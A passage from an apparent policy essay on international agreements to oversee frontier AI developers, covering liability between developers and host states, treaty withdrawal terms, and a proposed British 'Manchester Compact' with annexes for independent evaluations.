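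Fault also needs to be divided between the developer and the state. If the developer breaks the agreement on its own, the state should be liable only for poor supervision, as in the 2011 opinion. If the state orders the breach, the state should pay, and the developer should be responsible only for steps it could still have taken, such as giving notice. Without this rule, each would blame the other, and the body might have to bring two cases to recover one sum.

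A host state would want something in return, most plausibly reciprocity, with the United States accepting evaluators at its developers if China accepted them at its own. Both would probably insist on exempting military systems. The agreement could exempt a government's use of a model on its own secure systems but still cover the developer's civilian uses. That would leave a serious gap, but a smaller one than exempting every model that an army buys.

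If the host state refuses to sign, a contract between the developer and other governments is still worth having. The developer could keep its promises until the host state interfered, and the rule on failed evaluations would still apply. But the other governments should account for the risk of interference, for example by granting market access for one year at a time.

### How a state leaves

States rarely join an agreement they can't leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI might end. He assumed that the NATO countries and China would sign and that some states with weaker AI industries would not. None of the treaties he surveyed specified what conditions in the world would end the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with a single state that wanted to leave early.

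Finke judged possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four standards: whether they track the real level of risk, whether everyone can tell when someone has met them, how much control they leave to states, and whether they have worked before. The standards conflict. For example, a fixed end date is very easy to check but has little to do with risk, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks risk much better, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

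His recommended terms are:

- The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap.
- If the states can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.
- A state may withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He was worried that an outside state might suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up, and this notice period would let the members respond in time. It is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

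That reasoning makes sense for states, but it would be dangerous to let a developer's duties end with its government's membership, as Comsat's would have under Intelsat. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. A developer could prepare for such a run during the notice period and have a new model about five months after its government gave notice. It could also lobby its government to withdraw.

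The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes much stricter terms. A state that left the proposed agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of AI chips. If it raced towards superintelligence afterwards, the remaining members could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and eventually seize or disable its hardware. These terms would discourage withdrawal, but they could discourage joining just as much, and the United States and China are the two countries least likely to let others disable their data centres.

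For a three-sided agreement, 12 months' notice without the dismantling seems a reasonable compromise. The developer's contract should continue in its own right:

> If the host state withdraws, the developer remains bound for every covered model whose training began before the withdrawal takes effect. Its guarantee lasts for two years after that date.

After withdrawing, the host state could still forbid the developer to comply, but it would have to do so openly, and the guarantee would be with a bank in another country. A state could also give notice of withdrawal to escape an embarrassing inquiry. No withdrawal should therefore take effect while the body is investigating one of that state's developers, for up to, say, six months. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has a comparable rule, under which a state at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends.

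The term "extraordinary events" also needs to be defined to some extent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause containing that phrase, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited American hostility when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid. An AI agreement could require the departing state to give evidence of a specific event, such as a large training run outside the agreement. The other members couldn't stop a determined government from leaving, but they could check its explanation before deciding how to respond.

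### The Manchester Compact

Britain has created an opportunity to negotiate some of this. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

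The G20 is a good place to seek host-state consent because its members include the United States, China and the European Union. However, it is a poor counterparty for a contract because it has no permanent secretariat, it works by consensus, and its declarations are usually political promises rather than treaties. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are very important to the supply of chips, are not members in their own right.

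The parties to the compact would be governments, so companies would have no formal role unless the negotiators gave them one. Developers will no doubt influence the text by attending meetings and commenting on drafts, but they would still have no duties under it, as was the case after Dumfries House.

The negotiators could add two short annexes to the compact. In the first, host states would promise not to obstruct independent checks on their developers. In the second, each developer would accept those checks in a contract with an existing organisation that has the legal capacity to sign one. A government that disliked the second annex could still join the compact. The first would be more valuable, because a developer can offer a contract at any time but can't consent on its government's behalf.

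Britain could pilot the arrangement before the summit. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, so Britain could sign as one of its host states and promise to admit evaluators chosen by an independent body. DeepMind's American parent, Google, would also have to sign, and the United States could still interfere with anything stored on American servers. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The pilot would not need to wait for either, but without a statute the government's promise would depend on ministers continuing to honour it.
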